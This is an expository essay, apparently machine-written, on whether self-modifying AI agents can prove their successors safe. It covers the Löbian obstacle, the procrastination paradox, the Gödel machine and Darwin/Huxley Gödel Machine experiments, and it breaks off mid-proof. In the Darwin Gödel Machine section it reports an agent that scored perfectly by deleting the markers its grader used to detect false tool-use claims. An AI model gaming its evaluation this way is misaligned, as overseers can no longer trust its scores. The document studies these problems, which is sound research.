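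The sequence that starts at 3 runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that starts at 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and keeps growing for a very long time. It reaches 0 only after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0.

Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, presents the proof, which replaces the base in each term with ω:

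| Base | Term | Term written in its base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

Raising the base makes the number larger but leaves the ordinal unchanged, because ω replaces the base in both cases. Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. Each step therefore lowers the ordinal, and since no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, the sequence of numbers must end. The same fact about ordinals limits an agent to finitely many rewrites.

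PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. The ordinals used to prove the theorem all lie below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gentzen's consistency proof for PA, as Rathjen describes it, assigns an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA and gives a procedure for turning any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. A contradiction in PA would therefore produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀. If PA could prove that there are no such sequences, it could prove its own consistency.

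Goodstein considered a more general kind of sequence, in which the base may rise by any amount at each step. He showed that saying all of these sequences end is equivalent to saying that no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever. According to Rathjen, Goodstein's original manuscript also claimed that this result was unprovable in arithmetic, but he removed the passage after the logician Paul Bernays objected that the language of PA cannot refer to arbitrary sequences. Rathjen points out that Goodstein could have solved this problem by restricting the bases to those given by a simple kind of program. In 1982, Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that PA cannot show that the ordinary sequences, in which the base rises by one at each step, all end.

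How PA falls short is important for the agent. Let Ends(n) be the statement that the Goodstein sequence starting at n reaches 0.

- For each particular n, PA proves Ends(n).
- PA also proves the general statement "for every n, □Ends(n)". Each starting number corresponds to an ordinal below some finite tower of ω's, and there is a uniform recipe for writing a proof in PA that no sequence descends forever from below that tower.
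- PA does not prove "for every n, Ends(n)".

PA proves "for every n, □Ends(n)", and PA+1 contains the axiom "for every n, □Ends(n) → Ends(n)". Together, these give Goodstein's theorem in one step.

*Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) records that PA proves a claim about Goodstein sequences equivalent to a form of trust in PA. The first claim is that every Goodstein sequence ends if a simple kind of program determines how its base rises. The second, which is part of the soundness schema, is that whenever PA proves that a computation stops, the computation does stop.

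The variable in the schema is essential, because PA with only the instances □φ → φ for single sentences added can't prove Goodstein's theorem. Each instance adds nothing if PA proves φ, and otherwise follows from the true statement "φ has no proof in PA". Freund (2020) explains in *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* that adding true statements of this form, which state that no number has some checkable property, never enlarges the set of functions that a theory can prove to have a value for every input. But the length of a Goodstein sequence, as a function of its starting number, eventually grows faster than any function that PA can prove to have a value for every input.

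Logicians use ordinals to measure how much a theory can prove. Informally, a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal is the least ordinal along which induction suffices to prove the theory consistent. For PA it is ε₀. Walsh warns that this definition is hard to make precise because artificial representations of an ordinal can give absurd results, but it seems to work for natural ones. Freund cites a theorem of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that adding the schema with variables to PA is equivalent to adding induction up to ε₀. An agent that switches from PA+1 to PA loses exactly this principle and everything that depends on it.

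A successor at PA would probably lose little that matters for everyday safety proofs compared with its parent at PA+1. Suppose an agent runs a program only if it can prove that the program stops on every input. At PA+1, the agent can approve a program that takes any number and computes its Goodstein sequence to the end. Its successor at PA can approve the program for each particular number but not for all of them. Few people need such a program. Freund also points out that the good natural examples of statements unprovable in PA have the form "for every n, there is some m". Safety conditions such as "this program never overwrites the register" have a simpler form, and in 2020 he described the search for natural unprovable examples of this simpler form as one of the most interesting challenges in logic. The more serious loss is that the successor can trust fewer levels of successors than its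 parent could.

### Should a rational agent be able to take the step?

A person who trusts PA and learns that PA proves every case of Goodstein's theorem would accept the theorem immediately. It seems strange that an agent that reasons in PA cannot accept it, even though the agent can prove that every case has a proof.

Weaver made a complaint of this kind in 2005 in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, as part of a debate about predicativism, the view that mathematicians must build sets up from below. Feferman and Kurt Schütte had each argued that a predicativist can establish every ordinal below Γ₀, but not Γ₀ itself. Weaver objected to the idea that a rational person's reasoning could stop at such a point. If we can show that a rational actor would accept every statement in some set S, the actor should be able to see this too, and could then go further, for instance by asserting that S is consistent.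 So S cannot contain everything the actor would accept.

Weaver considers several ways to resist this argument. The actor may be a finitist, who does not recognise an infinite S as a legitimate set, or the actor's language may be unable to express the consistency of S. The actor may also see that each statement in S has an acceptable proof and yet be unable to accept them all. Weaver finds it hard to imagine plausible beliefs that would prevent this last step. For Γ₀, the argument from one stage to the next is essentially the same at every stage, so anyone who understands induction should be able to draw the general conclusion.

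An agent confined to PA is in the position that Weaver finds so implausible. The same problem arises without Goodstein sequences in any consistent theory T with enough arithmetic. Let φ(n) be the statement "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves that every φ(n) is provable. If n is not such a code, a calculation proves φ(n). If n is such a code, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). But T cannot prove "for every n, φ(n)", which is the statement that T is consistent.

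Weaver's complaint is persuasive about people, who are not obviously confined to any fixed set of axioms. It is less clear how designers should apply it to a machine that is confined to one. They could let the agent take the step for proofs in T, but that gives it the theory T+1, and the same complaint then applies to T+1. To answer the complaint fully, they would have to let the agent take the step for all its proofs, including those that already rely on the step.

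## What goes wrong if an agent is simply told to trust its own proofs?

Designers could try to supply the missing step as an axiom by adding the soundness schema to the agent's theory and letting it cover every proof in the enlarged theory, including proofs that use the schema itself. The resulting theory is inconsistent, so an agent that uses it can prove that any action is safe.

### A theory that contains its own soundness schema

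A program that lists a theory's axioms is enough to specify the theory. Let T* be the theory whose program lists the axioms of ZFC and, for every formula φ, the axiom □φ → φ, where □ means provability from the axioms that this same program lists. The program has to refer to its own code, which the diagonal lemma makes possible, as it did for Gödel's sentence. The new axioms of T* therefore concern proofs in T* itself, whereas those of T+1 concern proofs in T, a theory that is already fixed.

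The schema's instance for 0 = 1 states that T* is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T* is inconsistent.

A warehouse robot that used T* could prove Good(fire) by the argument in the previous section. That proof uses no facts about fires or warehouses, so a careless or hostile suggester could produce a similar one for any action, and the verifier would accept it. T* also proves that arson is worse than standing still, but the verifier only checks the proof it receives.

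*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) calls this the "self-endorsement hazard". It considers a system that must decide whether to accept claims such as "this model is safe". If the system can prove that its own acceptance of a claim guarantees that the claim is true, then by Löb's theorem it accepts the claim outright. A certifier built this way could approve a model without examining it.

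If ZFC is sound, its soundness schema is true, but the schema for T* is false because T* proves everything, including falsehoods. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) traces the problem to a circularity, in which the step from "provable" to "true" affirms all proofs at once, including proofs that may already have used that step.

An agent can have some of this trust if it doesn't know its own code. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) shows that, under mild conditions, a theory can't be true if it states both that it is true and exactly which program lists its theorems, though a true theory can state either one alone. The logician Timothy Carlson had already proved that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some machine, as long as it doesn't know which one. But this is little help to a parent that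 has to read its successor's code. To approve the successor because the two reason alike, the parent must know that the theory in that code is its own.

A milder instruction would keep the axioms the same and change what the agent may act on. Weaver imagines a machine that may perform an action once it has proved some sentence A, and suggests letting it also act once it has proved □A. This helps when an assistant program using the same theory reports that it has proved A, since the machine no longer has to check the assistant's proof line by line. It also helps when a proof of A would be astronomically long but the machine can easily show that one exists. But a parent has to judge its successor before the successor has found any proofs, so the parent has no particular □A to act on.

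Weaver shows that the machine cannot simply read □A ("A is provable") as A wherever it appears. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent". Without the references to provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", and the machine would conclude that PA is inconsistent.

### The button that nobody presses

The argument so far depends on the details of formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares give an example that needs almost no logic to show that a less rigid reasoner can also be harmed by trusting itself.

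An agent's goal is to press a certain button at some time, and it doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces exactly the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have found an argument that I will still press it eventually if I wait again.
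3. I reason well, and I will reason in the same way then, so any such argument will be correct.
4. Either way, I will press the button eventually.
5. So it is fine not to press it now.

The agent waits. At the next step nothing has changed, so it repeats the same argument and waits again, and it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after the person who always plans to do some piece of work later.

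The agent still has the goal of pressing the button, and at every step it believes that it will. But its only reason is that its later self will have a reason, and the later self's reason is of the same kind. The argument resembles a proof by induction with no base case, because the belief at each step depends on the belief at the next, and there is no step at which the agent actually presses the button.

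The agent also never sees evidence that it is wrong, because after a million steps without a press, it could still press the button at the next one. If it had believed that it would press the button within ten steps, it would have discovered the mistake at the eleventh.

### The same argument as a proof

Fallenstein and Soares turn this into a proof about an agent with a suggester and a verifier. There is one possible observation, so we can leave it out of the notation, and there are two actions, press and wait. The fallback policy is to press. The expected utilities are

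EU(press) = 1,

EU(wait) = EU(the action that the successor takes).

The successor is the same agent one step later, with the same suggester and verifier. If it waits too, the second equation reduces to EU(wait) = EU(wait), which doesn't determine a value. The natural choice is 0, since no version of the agent ever presses the button.

To wait, the agent needs a proof in its theory T that waiting is at least as good as the fallback. Call this target theorem W:

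EU(wait) ≥ 1.

The proof has four lines.

1. Either the successor presses the button, or T proves W. This follows from the successor's code, because its verifier lets it wait only if it has a proof of W.
2. If the successor presses the button, then EU(wait) = 1, so W holds.
3. If T proves W, then W holds.
4. So W holds.

Only line 3 relies on self-trust. It applies the soundness schema to the single sentence W, while the other lines need only the definitions and the code. If T is T*, line 3 is an axiom, so the suggester can submit this argument and the verifier will accept it. Because of this formally valid proof, the agent waits at every step instead of using the fallback its designers had chosen, which would have met the goal immediately.

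Lines 1 and 2 together give "W, or T proves W". Weaver discusses such sentences under the name "disjunctive trust". He finds it intuitive that a machine that has proved such a sentence should be allowed to act as if it had proved W, since either W is true, or W is provable and therefore true. The agent at the button reasons the same way, so the intuition needs some restriction.

### Why an agent that uses ZFC presses the button

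If the agent uses ordinary ZFC instead, lines 1 and 2 still hold, but it can no longer use line 3, because by Löb's theorem ZFC proves that line only if ZFC already proves W. The agent cannot trust its later self, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button instead. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox.

A perfect suggester would find a proof whenever one exists and report failure otherwise. No program can do this, but imagining such a suggester makes W easy to analyse. W is true exactly when the successor presses the button, and with a perfect suggester, the successor presses it exactly when ZFC does not prove W. So W is equivalent to its own unprovability, like Gödel's sentence G. If ZFC is consistent, it doesn't prove W, and W is true.

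So this agent could safely have waited once. If it somehow skipped a step, its successor would fail to find a proof of W and would press the button. The agent refuses to wait because it cannot prove that waiting is harmless. Refusing does no harm here, since pressing the button now is as good as pressing it later, but the same inability stops the warehouse robot from installing a better planning routine.

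The robot's argument and the button argument have the same form. In both, the successor either takes its default action or has a proof that another action is at least as good, and the parent infers that whatever the successor proves is true. But the robot's successor would base its proof on facts about a crate, a route and a floor, while the successor at the button could only repeat the parent's argument. Any solution to the obstacle has to permit the robot's argument but not the argument for never pressing the button.

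*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes this research as looking for conditions under which agents can reason about their successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism". Either one is easy to avoid alone, since T* is not conservative and ZFC is generally assumed to be consistent. Fallenstein and Soares report that versions of the button argument have exposed problems in two attempts to get around the obstacle, one of which uses probabilities instead of proofs.

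The descending levels of trust from the previous section pass this test. Suppose the agent starts at T+7 and its successors use T+6, T+5 and so on down to T, with T sound. At T+7, the agent trusts proofs in T+6, so it can prove that waiting is fine. It may wait seven times in all. At T it can no longer justify waiting, so it presses the button, as each of the seven agents that waited correctly expected. The agent acts because its trust eventually runs out, which is the same feature that made the levels unsatisfying. A design in which trust never runs out needs some other protection against endless delay.

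### Deadlines and discounting

Real machines don't run forever, and people usually care how soon a job is done, so the paradox may only be a puzzle about infinity.

A known deadline stops the informal argument. Suppose the agent must press the button by step 100. At step 100, it can no longer justify waiting by expecting to press the button later, so it presses. At step 99, it can wait because it correctly expects to press at step 100. The agent may therefore delay until the last step, but it still presses the button.

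T* remains inconsistent despite the deadline. By Löb's theorem, T* proves that waiting at step 100 meets the deadline, just as it proves that arson is acceptable. If the suggester submits that proof, the agent will miss the deadline.

The deadline also does not give an agent that uses ZFC any more trust in itself. To wait at step 99, the agent must prove that its successor will press at step 100. The successor would wait instead if it had a proof that waiting at step 100 meets the deadline. That claim is false, but ZFC cannot prove that the claim is unprovable in ZFC, because this would prove ZFC consistent. With the perfect suggester, the same problem arises at every earlier step, so the agent presses the button at step 1 even if it could have made good use of the other 99 steps. If the suggester is simple enough to simulate, the agent might be able to work out what its successor will do,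 but the Vingean principle rules out predicting the successor's actions.

Discounting gives later results less weight. Suppose pressing the button now is worth 1, pressing it at the next step is worth 0.99, and each further step of delay reduces the value by 1 percent. Waiting is worth at most 0.99. Even if the agent fully trusts its successor, the button argument shows only that waiting is worth at least 0.99, but the agent needs it to be worth at least 1. So the agent presses the button, unless its theory is inconsistent and proves the target theorem anyway. An agent that doesn't mind delay has the same reason to press now if it expects a 1 percent chance at each step that the button will break.

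This remedy changes the agent's goal, because it discounts later results. At a discount of 1 percent per step, a result 500 steps away counts for less than 1 percent of its full value. Even if the designers didn't mind when the agent finished, it would prefer a very poor result now to an excellent one 500 steps later.

Discounting also fails if the reward grows faster than the discount reduces it. If the agent loses 10 percent of the value at each step but the reward doubles, pressing after t steps is worth 1.8ᵗ, and it is always better to wait one more step. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't find the best time to press, because there isn't one. In the original procrastination paradox, pressing at once achieves the highest possible value, and the agent misses it because of a bad inference. Fallenstein and Soares avoid growing rewards by keeping the utility at each step between 0 and 1 and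 requiring the discount weights to have a finite sum.

Under those conditions, discounting changes the logical form of the claim that the agent has to prove. Let γₜ be the weight of step t, and let EU(a, t) be the expected utility at that step if the agent now takes action a. Fallenstein and Soares show that "a is at least as good as the default" is equivalent to the following statement:

for all m and n, Σₜ₌₀ᵐ γₜ·EU(a, t) + Σₜ₌ₘ₊₁^∞ γₜ ≥ Σₜ₌₀ⁿ γₜ·EU(default, t).

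The left side adds the utility from a through step m to the greatest possible utility at every later step. The right side counts only the utility from the default through step n. If a is worse than the default, then for large enough m and n the left side is smaller than the right. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the tenth step can contribute at most 1/1024. When the utilities, the weights and their total are all computable rational numbers, a calculation can check each pair m and n, so it can find a pair for which any false claim of this kind fails.

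If the claim "this program never overwrites the register" is false, it fails at some particular step, whereas "the agent will press the button eventually" can be false without failing at any particular step. The discounted claim is more like the one about the register, so the parent could trust its successor's proofs if it knew only that T is consistent. But the parent cannot prove in T that T is consistent.

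## Does the Gödel machine escape the obstacle?

The warehouse robot of the previous sections compares an action with a fixed default, standing still. The Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that uses proofs to justify rewriting itself, instead compares making a rewrite now with not making it now, taking into account any rewrites it would make later. This lets it approve some changes without trusting its own theory. But the obstacle returns when a rewrite would change how the machine searches for proofs in order to improve the search, and even a machine that did trust its theory would have difficulty proving that rewriting now is better than waiting.

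Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Several systems have adopted the name since 2025, but they test each new version instead of proving anything about it.

### From the first program to the switch

The machine starts with a program p, which has two parts. A problem solver deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. Meanwhile, a proof searcher looks for a better program, which may replace all of p, including the searcher itself.

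The searcher works in a theory T, whose axioms are part of p. They cover six subjects:

- the hardware, for example that a certain counter goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere;
- rewards and costs, for example that total reward grows by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1;
- the environment, as far as the designers know how it behaves;
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols;
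- the initial contents of memory, including p;
- the utility function u, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

A program can contain its own full description without circularity, since some programs print their own code.

The searcher runs small programs that write proofs, rather than listing proofs in order of length. Schmidhuber calls these programs proof techniques. A technique can add a line to a proof only by calling an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of memory contains at a given time. Invalid lines therefore can't get in, and the machine needs no separate verifier. Recording memory contents is an unusual step in a formal proof, because it lets the machine run a computation and read off the result instead of deriving it.

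Each technique w has a probability P(w), which is lower for longer techniques. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ·P(w) steps. If a technique with a probability of one in a thousand can find a proof, the whole search takes at most a few thousand times as long as running that technique alone. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in its order of complexity because this slowdown factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. But the factor can be enormous, since a technique of 100 instructions, each chosen from a set of ten, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

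When a technique has proposed a new program, the machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem:

u(the new program takes over at time t₁) > u(p keeps running at time t₁).

The time t₁ is slightly in the future because the check and the switch take time. If t₁ hasn't passed, the machine sets a particular bit of memory to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and starts the new program. Otherwise the search continues.

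### What the optimality theorem guarantees

If p keeps running, its searcher may find other programs later, and the right-hand side of the target theorem includes their value. Suppose the searcher is about to find an excellent program, and the current candidate is a small improvement but would delete the searcher. Then the target theorem for the candidate is false, so a machine with true axioms will wait.

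Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this. It states that if the utility function can be formalised and T is consistent, then whenever the machine rewrites itself, starting the new program immediately has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem states almost exactly this.

The guarantee is narrower than the word "global" suggests, because a far better program may exist that the searcher could not find within the machine's lifetime. The theorem also holds trivially for a machine that never proves a target theorem, so it doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself.

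The theorem also requires T to be sound, at least for target theorems, because a T that is merely consistent could have a false axiom and prove that a harmful rewrite is better.

In a list of frequently asked questions, Schmidhuber responds to the concern that the target theorem covers only the first rewrite, so that later ones could be destructive. He replies that the machine makes the first rewrite only if it is provably useful given all the later rewrites it makes possible. A single proof therefore covers the first rewrite and every later one. This is a correct reading of the target theorem, but it requires T to prove something about every rewrite that a successor might make based on its own proofs.

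### Two objections from Fallenstein and Soares

Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as a special case of their agent with a suggester and a verifier. The machine's fallback policy is to become the same kind of agent at the next step, with the same fallback policy.

The Löbian obstacle stops a Gödel machine from rewriting itself into another Gödel machine with the same theory. The machine can accept only successors with weaker theories, as the agent that started at T+7 did.

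Their other objection concerns the fallback, in which the machine makes no rewrite now and its searcher goes on looking for proofs in T. The machine can't prove that T is consistent. If T is inconsistent, the searcher could find a contradiction, use it to prove a target theorem for some arbitrary program, and install that program, which might happen to be the best one possible. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better than the fallback, the machine would have to rule this out, and it can't. This differs from the parent's usual problem, which is that an inconsistency might make its successor bad.

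Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a Gödel machine cannot prove that any action is strictly better than its fallback. If that were true without exception, it would never rewrite itself.

### How much trust the target theorem needs

One of Schmidhuber's own examples is an exception. The machine's first problem solver begins with a very long set-up phase that earns nothing, while the environment gives the highest possible reward for each press of a lever. T can prove that a program that starts pressing now will earn the maximum at every remaining step, and that any future that begins with more set-up loses at least one step's reward. Even an inconsistent searcher that found the perfect program by accident could not recover that reward. The target theorem therefore holds whether or not later proofs in T can be trusted, and the machine can switch.

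However, the new program only presses a lever and doesn't search for proofs, so it produces no proofs that would need to be trusted. Schmidhuber calls such environments uninteresting and notes that the machine may delete its proof searcher in them.

He also gives a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, so that the machine may make any change it can prove does no harm. Under this version, it could replace itself with an exact copy if copying used no resources. Both sides of the comparison would then be the same number, and T can prove that a number is at least as large as itself. The machine would therefore approve a successor with the same theory without using the soundness schema. The warehouse robot cannot use this argument because it has to compare its successor with standing still.

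A successor is only useful if it differs from its parent, and Schmidhuber suggests a modest difference. It may be easy, he writes, to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the negligible time the change takes. But a faster searcher finds target theorems sooner, and so installs new programs sooner. This is a gain only if the new programs really are better. The natural proof therefore uses the claim

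for every program s and time t, if T proves that switching to s at t is better, then it is better.

The claim covers only one formula, but Löb's theorem still applies, as it did to Good(b) for the warehouse robot. If T proved the claim, T would also prove that switching to any program at any time is an improvement, even if that program does nothing but stop.

Even if the machine could assume that T is sound, that wouldn't be enough to prove the target theorem. It could conclude that every later rewrite would be an improvement, whether or not it adopts the faster searcher, but not which searcher would find the better programs. The two would try their techniques at different moments and read different memory contents, so the slower one might find an excellent program that the faster one misses. The proof requires an upper limit on how well the unmodified machine could do, and soundness doesn't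 supply one.

Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, it is 8 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent should be able to prove that it must go to the supermarket now and postpone everything less urgent. This works if its later decisions are the same whether or not it goes, because they then cancel out when the two options are compared. But an agent that has eaten and one that hasn't will receive different inputs, and their proof searchers may find different proofs. The agent would have to show that the value of the meal outweighs the effect of any such difference.

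Schmidhuber isn't worried that his machine has to ignore some improvements for lack of a proof, because he thinks humans can't do much about them either. This is reasonable for contrived cases, such as environments built to make every target theorem unprovable. It is less convincing for a faster proof searcher, because designers can use their own belief that T is sound to judge the change.

More recent theoretical work hasn't removed the difficulty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) aligns a self-improvement scheme with the Gödel machine by giving it a theory and a utility function as read-only data, and presents a proof that the optimality guarantee carries over. If the two frameworks are equivalent, the objections carry over too. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) starts from the improvements that a Gödel machine must ignore. It describes systems that construct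 a stronger successor, which overcomes some of the old limits but has an undecidable sentence of its own. Such a system goes beyond what the parent can prove, so it gives up the guarantee that proof was meant to provide.

### The asteroid

Designers could make the target theorem easier to prove by going back to a fixed default. The value of a fixed default doesn't depend on what a searcher may find later, so the lucky accident no longer matters. The first objection remains, and the new problem is that a fixed default may be far too easy to beat.

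Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use an asteroid to argue against rules that require only an improvement. In a version adapted to the warehouse robot, an asteroid is about to destroy the warehouse, so standing still is worth nothing. The suggester offers a successor that will deflect the asteroid, deliver one crate, and then stack pallets in the car park for the rest of its existence. One delivered crate is better than none, so the proof is valid and the robot installs the successor. A successor that deflected the asteroid and then went back to work would have been far better, but the rule doesn't require the robot to compare the two. The loss is permanent because the installed successor doesn't share the robot's goal and so won't correct the mistake.

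Before accepting the pallet-stacker, a Gödel machine would have to prove that doing so is better than continuing to search. That claim is likely to be false if there is time to find something better before the asteroid arrives. The comparison with further search makes target theorems hard to prove, but it also keeps the machine from accepting the first option that is better than disaster.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

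In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement for proof. They think that, in practice, most changes to an AI system cannot be proved beneficial. An extra testing tool, for instance, sounds like an improvement, but a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the system in another.

Their system improves coding agents. A coding agent here is a Python program that lets a large language model read, write and run code. The language model itself stays fixed, and only the program around it changes. Each round has four steps:

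1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent's logs from earlier tests go to a language model, which proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score.

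A new agent doesn't have to be better than its parent to be kept. In the main run, the ancestors of the best agent included two that scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that lineage. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, the system made less progress, because one bad change made later improvements harder. Progress also levelled off early when they didn't update the agent that writes the changes.

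Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, the best agents had new tools for viewing and editing parts of a file. These agents also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one. The researchers then tested the agents with other language models, and on the benchmark that the search hadn't used.

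| Benchmark and conditions | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same language model as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

These gains carry over to conditions not used in selection. The Löbian obstacle does not arise, because no agent has to prove anything about its successor's reasoning. The system is also less self-referential than Schmidhuber's machine, because the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive are fixed and no agent can edit them.

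### What a parent learns from a test

A test score is an estimate from a sample. Most new agents that passed a first check faced 60 tasks on SWE-bench, and only the most promising went on to 200. An agent that can solve half of all such tasks will often score from about 37 to 63 percent on a random 60. Choosing the highest-scoring of many agents also favours lucky ones. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The first agent, which nobody had selected for its score, got almost the same result on both.

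Sampling error of this size is tolerable for average performance but not for rare disasters. If a successor completes 200 independent trials without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Using the same method to show that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the trials. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) similarly cautions that benchmark gains in this family of systems do not by themselves establish safety, generality, or improvement outside the tested conditions.

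An agent can also raise its score without getting better at what the designers care about. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce hallucination, specifically cases where an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect these claims. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the main experiments, which they ran in isolated environments with strict time limits. But they warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment with each generation.

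A proof can fail in a similar way, since a wrong utility function leads to valid proofs about the wrong goal. But when the axioms are true, a proof that a program never overwrites a register covers every input, while a test covers only the inputs that someone tried.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Schmidhuber's target theorem accounts for all the later rewrites that a change makes possible, whereas a benchmark score measures only the agent that took the test. Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (ICLR 2026) that an agent with a high score may produce much worse successors than an agent with a mediocre score.

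Wang and colleagues' system also grows a tree of coding agents that edit their own code, but it chooses which branch to extend using a measure that combines the benchmark results of an agent's descendants. The system is named after the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues show that knowing the measure's true value would be enough to achieve the Gödel machine, but their system can only estimate it from the descendants it has already produced and tested.

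On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the system outperformed earlier methods of this kind and took less time. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the system scored 56.7 percent on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. That score isn't directly comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0 percent, because the two systems used different language models. To check for overfitting, Wang and colleagues took the agent developed on SWE-bench Verified and tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark. It did better there than SWE-agent, a leading open-source agent designed by people, when both used GPT-5-mini.

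The measure partly addresses the question Schmidhuber gave his proof searcher, which was what a change will lead to later. But its estimates are based on past samples. A hundred successful descendants are good evidence about a parent's next descendant if it resembles them. A successor that is much more capable, or that works in new surroundings, may not resemble them, and these are the cases for which Fallenstein wanted the AI to reason abstractly.

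Later systems have scored higher and can modify more of themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* cites a 2026 result by Liu and colleagues, who reached 78.3 percent on the same 60 tasks with a small open-weight model. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, part of which the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) applies the Gödel machine name to coding agents that improve by "comparative evolution".

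One system, AIDE², keeps a rewrite of itself only after an evaluation that is hidden from it. Hiding the evaluation makes it harder for an agent to tailor its code to the test, as long as the agent cannot change the evaluation or the rule that requires it.

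## Can logical theories be built so that trust never runs out?

Yes, but every known method has a drawback. Logicians have found endless sequences of theories in which each theory proves that the next is sound, but these theories also prove falsehoods. Other endless sequences contain only sound theories, but each theory can prove the next sound only for claims of a simple form, such as "this program never overwrites the register". A third design uses the same theory at every step, but its agents prove only that the world will stay safe for an unspecified number of steps.

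### Four aims

A full solution would give an agent four things:

- an endless chain of successors, each of which its parent approves by proof;
- the step from cases to a general claim, so that an agent that proves "for every n, I can prove φ(n)" may conclude "for every n, φ(n)";
- trust in its own proofs, so that it can act once it knows that a proof exists, without writing the proof out;
- trust in an identical prover outside itself, such as an assistant program that uses the same theory.

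Taken literally, the last three are impossible. To trust its own proofs, or those of an identical prover, an agent would need the soundness schema for its own theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory might allow the step from cases to a general claim, and Weaver showed that no consistent theory T containing PA does. His counterexample is again T's consistency, which T cannot prove even though it proves that every case of it is provable.

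These three aims can therefore be met only in a weakened form. The endless chain is different because each theory only has to prove that another theory can be trusted.

### Why the obvious endless sequence fails

The hierarchy T+n runs out because it has a lowest level, so the obvious remedy is a sequence without one. Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be theories, each Tₙ consisting of PA and the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent using T₀ could install a successor using T₁, which could install one using T₂, and so on forever.

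In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, which looks circular because each theory's axioms mention the next theory.

Unfortunately, every theory in that sequence is inconsistent. To prove this, let U be PA with the extra axiom "at least one of the theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … is consistent". We can reason in U as follows.

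1. Some Tₙ is consistent. This is the extra axiom.
2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, because this is one instance of the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁.
3. So Tₙ proves that at least one of the theories is consistent. Since Tₙ also contains PA, it proves everything that U proves.
4. Tₙ is consistent, so U is consistent too.

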